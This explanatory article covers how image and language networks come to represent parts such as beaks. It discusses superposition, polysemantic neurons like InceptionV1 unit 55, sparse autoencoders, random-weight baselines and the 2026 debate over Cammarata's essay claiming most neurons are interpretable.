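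The formula also needs the slopes of a trained network or kernel machine, so nobody could use it to predict, from the photographs and labels alone and before any fitting, that a bird recogniser will learn beaks. The face result doesn't show that the formula can predict parts, because a network that has to find glasses is bound to depend on the area around the eyes, and the eyes are always in roughly the same place in those photographs. The formula doesn't determine what each unit detects either. In the three-pixel example, a single filter of (1.41, −1.41, 0) beside an idle one gives the same table as the two opposite filters. Any rotation of a layer leaves *W*ᵀ*W* unchanged, including one that turns separate beak and wheel detectors into units that respond to a mixture of both.

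### How many examples a hierarchy takes

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2024), Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues built parts into the data by generating artificial examples from a hierarchy of rules, much like Hinton's sketch of a bird. Each category is a short sequence of high-level features, each of those is a sequence of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. At every step, the program picks at random from *m* equivalent variants. A "beak" might appear as any of eight pairs of lines, which are interchangeable at the level above.

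With *n*_c categories and *L* levels, they found that deep networks need about

*n*_c × *m*^*L*

examples to learn the task. For 10 categories, 8 variants and 3 levels, this is 10 × 8³ = 5,120. If each feature consists of two lower-level ones, a single example involves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, so there are 10 × 8⁷, or about 21 million, possible examples. The network needs roughly one in 4,000 of them. Shallow networks do far worse, because the number they need grows exponentially with the size of the input.

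Deep networks can learn from so few examples because variants of the same feature have the same correlations with the categories. If two pairs of lines are both beaks, they occur equally often with the category "bird" and equally rarely with "truck". In a small sample, chance differences hide this. With about *n*_c × *m*^*L* examples, the correlations between low-level groups and categories exceed the sampling noise, and a network can start to treat equivalent groups alike. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by swapping variants in the input and measuring how much the hidden activations changed. The networks needed about as many examples to become insensitive to the swaps as they did to learn the task.

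Only this one of the three accounts yields something like a part. Hinton's beak unit required one arrangement of edges, whereas a layer that treats equivalent variants alike would respond to all of them. The theory also explains why labels for whole objects can be enough. The label "bird" is only weakly correlated with any one pair of lines, but with enough examples the correlation is still measurable.

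However, the program that generates the artificial data puts the parts there, and the theory predicts when a network will find them, not whether photographs contain them. The artificial data have no background, overlapping objects or lighting, and every feature has its own fixed place. Nobody knows the right values of *m* and *L* for real photographs. Fitting the formula to ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 categories gives *m*^*L* = 1,300, which would allow about 11 variants at each of three levels. That seems low for the ways a bird's head can look, but the calculation assumes the theory is right, so it can't test it.

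Gonzalez-Garcia's group provided a rough check. They found that an AlexNet trained from random weights on a small set of photographs scored lower for parts than one trained first on ImageNet. More examples gave better part detectors, as the theory predicts, but almost any other theory of learning would predict the same. A sharper test would train networks on increasing numbers of bird photographs and look for the point at which their hidden layers start to respond alike to different kinds of beak. Even a positive result would apply only to the layer as a whole, because a layer can respond alike to different beaks without containing a unit that detects beaks.

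## Single neurons or combinations of neurons (2020 to 2026)

If a layer responds to beaks but none of its units detects them, a combination of units must represent them. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about how common this is. Many came to believe that networks routinely spread features over several units, so inspecting units one by one would show meaningless mixtures. In October 2026, a former proponent of that view published a long essay against it. Most recent experiments concern language models, which predict text, so they provide only indirect evidence about image networks.

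### A unit for cat faces and car fronts

Researchers who study this question usually call units "neurons", and they call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. In 2017, Olah's group noticed that pictures of this unit contained cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* later described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

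Units like this make circuits hard to trace. A positive weight from a wheel unit to a car unit is easy to interpret, but a positive weight from unit 55 could lead to a unit that detects cars, cats, or neither.

The cats and cars might share some trait that nobody had noticed. An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are polysemantic neurons*, describes how to check. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explainer, researchers tried such tests on neurons like this one and found that only cats and cars activated them. But such tests rule out only the traits that somebody thought of.

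### Three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines superposition as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions (here, units). Some units must then help represent more than one feature.

Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and the network needs to detect beaks, wheels and printed text. Unit A is active for beaks and text, and unit B for wheels and text. Three units in the next layer can then recover the features from A and B:

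| In the picture | A | B | Beak: ReLU(A − B) | Wheel: ReLU(B − A) | Text: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beak and wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works unless a picture contains both a beak and a wheel, in which case the next layer wrongly detects text and misses both. If each feature appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the other, both appear in one picture in 10,000. In exchange for this rare error, the network can represent a third feature with the same two units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example with five concepts in two neurons, where each extra concept increases the risk of confusion.

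Superposition would also make the results of switching off single units misleading. When the input is a picture of text, switching off A leaves A = 0 and B = 1, so the next layer responds as it would to a wheel.

A polysemantic neuron does not by itself show that a network uses superposition. When Bau's group rotated a layer, the new units responded to mixtures of features, although the layer had no more features than before.

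*Zoom In* used the car circuit in InceptionV1 as its example of superposition in a real network. Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature across several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog units, and that later units could recover it, as the beak unit in the table recovers its own feature by computing A − B.

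Nick Cammarata withdrew this interpretation in October 2026, writing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that no later unit reads that combination. He added that this was the only such circuit his group had shown or he had ever seen, and that he knew of no other published example. Without a later unit that separates cars from dogs, the circuit shows only that a car unit has positive weights to units that also respond to dogs. Those units may respond to something cars and dogs share.

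Small artificial networks provide better evidence that superposition can happen. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used a task with 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four. The answer was "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group were on, so each group was a feature the network had to detect. A network with eight hidden units was right 78.7% of the time.

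They then split each hidden unit in two, divided its incoming weights between the halves, and removed the smallest weights so that the network had no more weights than before. After further training, accuracy rose to 99.4% if they had kept each group's inputs together and to 88.7% if they had divided the inputs at random. Two features interfere with each other only if all eight of their inputs reach the same unit. If each input goes to one of the two halves at random, the chance of that is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128.

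The same change improved several networks that classify photographs, including a convolutional one. That fits superposition, but accuracy could also rise for other reasons. Kong and colleagues also deliberately used too few hidden units in the artificial task, and the eight groups had nothing in common, so a unit that handled two groups had to mix unrelated things. A network with too few units for photographs can instead use one unit for a broader category, such as the heads of all animals.

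### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

If features do share units, researchers need a way to separate them. One way is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of one layer while leaving that layer's weights unchanged. This method is closely related to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but it uses a layer's activations instead of the pixels in a patch.

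Let *x* be the list of a layer's activations at one position in a picture. The sparse autoencoder first computes an activation for each entry in its dictionary:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is a list of weights, the dot stands for a weighted sum and *c*ᵢ is a bias. It then tries to rebuild the original activations:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Each *d*ᵢ is a direction, which means a fixed proportion in which the layer's units are active together. Training adjusts all of these numbers except *x* to minimise

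loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ × (length of *d*ᵢ).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the dictionary, more strongly when *λ* is larger. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making *f*ᵢ tiny and *d*ᵢ very long.

In the two-unit example, suppose the dictionary has the length-1 directions (1, 0) for beaks, (0, 1) for wheels and (0.71, 0.71) for text. When the layer's activations are (1, 1), the autoencoder could rebuild them from the beak and wheel directions, each with an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2*λ*. It could also use the text direction alone, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41*λ*. Text gives the smaller penalty, and it is also the right answer for nearly every picture that produces these activations, because text is much more common than a beak beside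 a wheel.

A dictionary entry can also be tested by removing its contribution and letting the network finish its calculation:

new *x* = *x* − *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Removing text from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), so the next layer signals nothing, whereas switching off unit A made it signal a wheel. For a bird recogniser, the experimenter would remove the beak entry and check whether the network starts to confuse species that differ mainly in their beaks.

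### The missing curve detectors

Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). The ten known curve units in layer 3b don't cover every angle, and features spread over several units might fill the gaps.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers, using ten positions from each ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so Gorton favoured those with strong activations. In layers 3a and 3b, the dictionaries had eight times as many entries as there were units to describe. To interpret the entries, Gorton sampled photographs from ten levels of activation instead of looking only at those that produced the strongest activations.

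Some of the entries matched the known curve units. Others responded to drawn curves at angles for which the layer has no curve unit. This is much better evidence than a label based on pictures, because the drawn curves test every entry at every angle in the same way.

Unit 359 in the same layer responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three entries, one for each angle and one for both. Gorton suspected that the entry for both angles was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of *λ*. As *λ* rose, that entry became weaker and the other two stronger. This supports the view that the unit mixes two separate features, but it also means that the list of features depends on *λ*, which the researcher chooses.

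Another unit, 376, responds to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder seemed to split it into an entry for boundaries in general and one for furry boundaries. The need to split this unit is less clear, because furry boundaries are a kind of boundary and a person could describe the unit in a short phrase.

Gorton presented these cases as examples and didn't try to show how common they are. In the first version of the study, Gorton also assumed that each feature in layers 3a and 3b lies within a single branch, a group of units with filters of one size. In a later experiment on all the branches of layer 3b, many features were spread across branches, though curve features were among the most concentrated. Gorton doesn't report the same search on an untrained InceptionV1, so the study doesn't show how many such features random weights would produce.

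### Features with more than one direction

Curves may be better described as one feature with two numbers, one for how strongly a curve is present and one for its angle, than as a fixed number of separate features. The angle varies continuously, so a bigger dictionary could always add an entry between two existing ones.

Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the startup Goodfire, described something similar for whole objects in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution. In the vision models that Goodfire studies, a rabbit takes up a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another. The company has also published an animation in which the activity for a walking wolf moves in step with the animal. Balsam takes this to mean that the model represents the animal, its parts and its position together. An animation of one wolf only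 illustrates this idea. The idea matters for beaks because they can be open or closed and face any way, so a dictionary that gives each feature a single direction might need dozens of entries for them.

### Similar scores from random weights

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to check by hand, so researchers often have a language model score them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect anything the network learned in training (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They used transformers, the design behind most language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers.

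A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a trained transformer and on several versions with random weights. In two of these, the embeddings were random too, but each token had the same embedding wherever it appeared. As a control, they also gave the trained network new noise each time a token appeared, so repeats of the same token looked different.

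They scored 100 features from each autoencoder as follows:

1. A language model looks at passages that activate the feature and writes a short explanation.
2. A language model receives that explanation along with passages in which some tokens have marks around them.
3. It decides whether the marks are around the tokens that really activate the feature.

In many settings, particularly with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The version with fresh noise scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations gave a similar result.

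Heap and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why a random network can do well, and left open which is right. One is that words already have structure before the network processes them. If "beak" always has the same embedding, even random layers will tend to give it a recognisable pattern of activity. A sparse autoencoder can turn this pattern into a feature that is easy to explain ("the word 'beak'"), though the network has learned nothing about birds. The other explanation is that random layers make the structure sparser.

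The features did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which the researchers measured using entropy. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

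Earlier work on one-layer transformers, however, had found that the scores separated trained from random networks quite well. In a study of networks trained on chess games, sparse autoencoders also recovered considerably more meaningful structure from the trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may differ from chess because a rare word usually goes with a rare concept, whereas useful ideas in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare.

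Their experiments did not include images, where a random network has less of an advantage because two photographs of beaks almost never have the same pixels, while the word "beak" is the same every time. Still, Saxe's group showed that random filters already respond selectively to stripes, so an autoencoder trained on a random image network could well find features for stripes, colours and simple textures. A high average score for the autoencoder's features would therefore not be evidence of learned beak detectors.

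In vision, Le's group compared single units in a trained network with those in an untrained one, and Adebayo's group randomised the weights behind saliency maps. Neither experiment tested sparse autoencoders. For a beak feature, the equivalent of entropy would be the variety of beaks it responds to. A learned feature should respond to both a parrot's hooked beak and a heron's straight one, while a feature that comes from the pixels rather than from training might respond only to orange triangles.

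### The V-shaped neuron

Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* before he moved to Goodfire. In his essay, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, he argued that the main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 had been misread and that most neurons can be understood on their own.

He had spent years with the pictures of unit 55 before he asked what single thing it might detect, and he decided almost at once that it was a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it responds to V-shaped flames too, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

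These examples, which include a pool table, contradict the claim that such units respond only to cats and cars. Still, it is easy to find a common description for a set of pictures after seeing them. The post on superposition mentions vision neurons that respond to "poetry" and "dice". Someone might suggest that both consist of small dark marks on a pale background. If that is what the unit detects, dominoes and sheet music should activate it too, and the description is of little use until someone has checked.

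Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. Whether the unit is polysemantic then depends partly on whether we describe what it detects as two objects or as one shape.

A unit that detects V shapes would probably also respond to many beaks. If a researcher tested it only on photographs of birds, it might look like a beak detector.

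The dog units in the car circuit may have a similar explanation. thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the debate, quotes Cammarata as saying that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units for poses, each of which responds to the same pose in cars, dogs and other objects. Positive weights from a car unit to a unit like that would make sense.

### Growing offshoots

Cammarata thinks that a process he calls recursive generalization happens instead of superposition. In this process, a neuron extends during training from one thing to related things, then from those to others, like a branch growing smaller branches. In his example from a language model, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last look unrelated because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

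He traces the idea to a 2021 study of CLIP that he worked on. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a neuron from that study that responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers found most of CLIP's neurons easy to interpret, although many responded to several kinds of picture with a common theme.

Cammarata's strongest claim about image networks comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on design problems that made the late layers overflow and on weak tools for studying them. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all were broadly interpretable.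 Smaller networks had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

If this holds up, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks mix unrelated things whenever they run short of units. But the last layer is a favourable place to look for interpretable units, because it is just below the output and the labels are things like kinds of car. ImageNet has no "beak" category, so a beak unit would have to appear in an earlier layer. Cammarata says the network is legible at every layer, but the 99 to 100% figure is only for the last one.

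Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's 2023 experiment also seems to point the other way. People had to predict which of two photographs activated a unit more, and they did about as well on GoogLeNet, the original InceptionV1, as on eight other networks, most of them newer and larger. If better designs made units much easier to understand, people would probably have done better on some of those networks. However, the two tests measure different things, since people can make this prediction without knowing whether the unit has one meaning or three. It would be useful to run the same experiment on Cammarata's retrained networks.

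### Replies, and the evidence from language models

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture, as IBTimes UK reports. He thought the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

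Nanda's objection about definitions also applies to the reported percentages. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. The 1.7% were neurons for which another language model could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in activity. A neuron can have one main meaning without passing that test, so only part of the increase comes from better tools. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, though he says the exact share depends on the thresholds chosen.

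In a companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. To test whether weak activations matter, they first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they studied. This raised the model's error by only 2.9%, which suggests that a description of a neuron can focus on its strong activity.

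They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons drove them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were "genuinely polysemantic". Automated research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

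That test has the same weakness as the experiments in which people chose between strong and weak photographs. A description as vague as "something about birds" would often be enough to tell a passage that activates a beak neuron from a random passage. A more impressive result is that the descriptions could be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, so the paper is not an independent check on his essay.

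*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B responded both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron made the answer "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone.

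In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That seems low if superposition is common. In the example with beaks, wheels and text, unit A has positive weights to both the beak unit and the text unit, so it contributes to both whenever it is active. Only unit B's activity distinguishes the two.

These results may not carry over to image networks, but researchers can apply the same method to them. For example, they could test which categories unit 55 makes more likely when it responds to a cat, and whether it makes the same categories more likely when it responds to a car.

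### What each view predicts about a beak

Suppose someone marks the beaks in a large set of photographs and uses them to search a network trained to recognise birds for whatever detects beaks. The main views differ on what the search would find.

| | Best beak detector | What else activates the units involved | In a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main job per unit | A single unit, though perhaps a broader one than "beak" | Things that resemble beaks, such as thorns or pointed snouts | The unit covers a broader category, such as animals' heads |
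| Several related units | A group, with each unit covering some shapes or angles | Other parts that resemble those beaks | Fewer units, each covering more kinds of beak |
| Superposition | A direction: a weighted sum of units, some with negative weights | Unrelated things, such as printed text | More unrelated things share each unit |

Gonzalez-Garcia's scores for AlexNet, 2.1% for the best single unit and 6.6% for a pool of 28, are some evidence for the second row. But pooling merged the units' detections without allowing negative weights, so it could not have revealed the kind of direction described in the third row.

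The difference can be large. Suppose the two-unit example is tested on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 contain a beak, 100 contain a wheel and 100 contain text, and each pair of features appears together in exactly one picture. Unit A is active in 199 pictures, and only about half of them contain a beak. The combination A − B is positive in 99 pictures, and all of them contain a beak. Merging the detections of A and B would be less accurate than using A alone, because it would add the pictures of wheels.

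A fair test would therefore fit a weighted sum of units on one set of photographs and compare it with the best single unit on another set. If the sum does no better, the beak has a unit of its own. If it does much better, the explanation depends on which units helped. Units for other beaks, seen from other angles, would support the second row. Superposition would be the better explanation if the improvement came from subtracting units for wheels or printed text, and if the weights of later units did the same subtraction.
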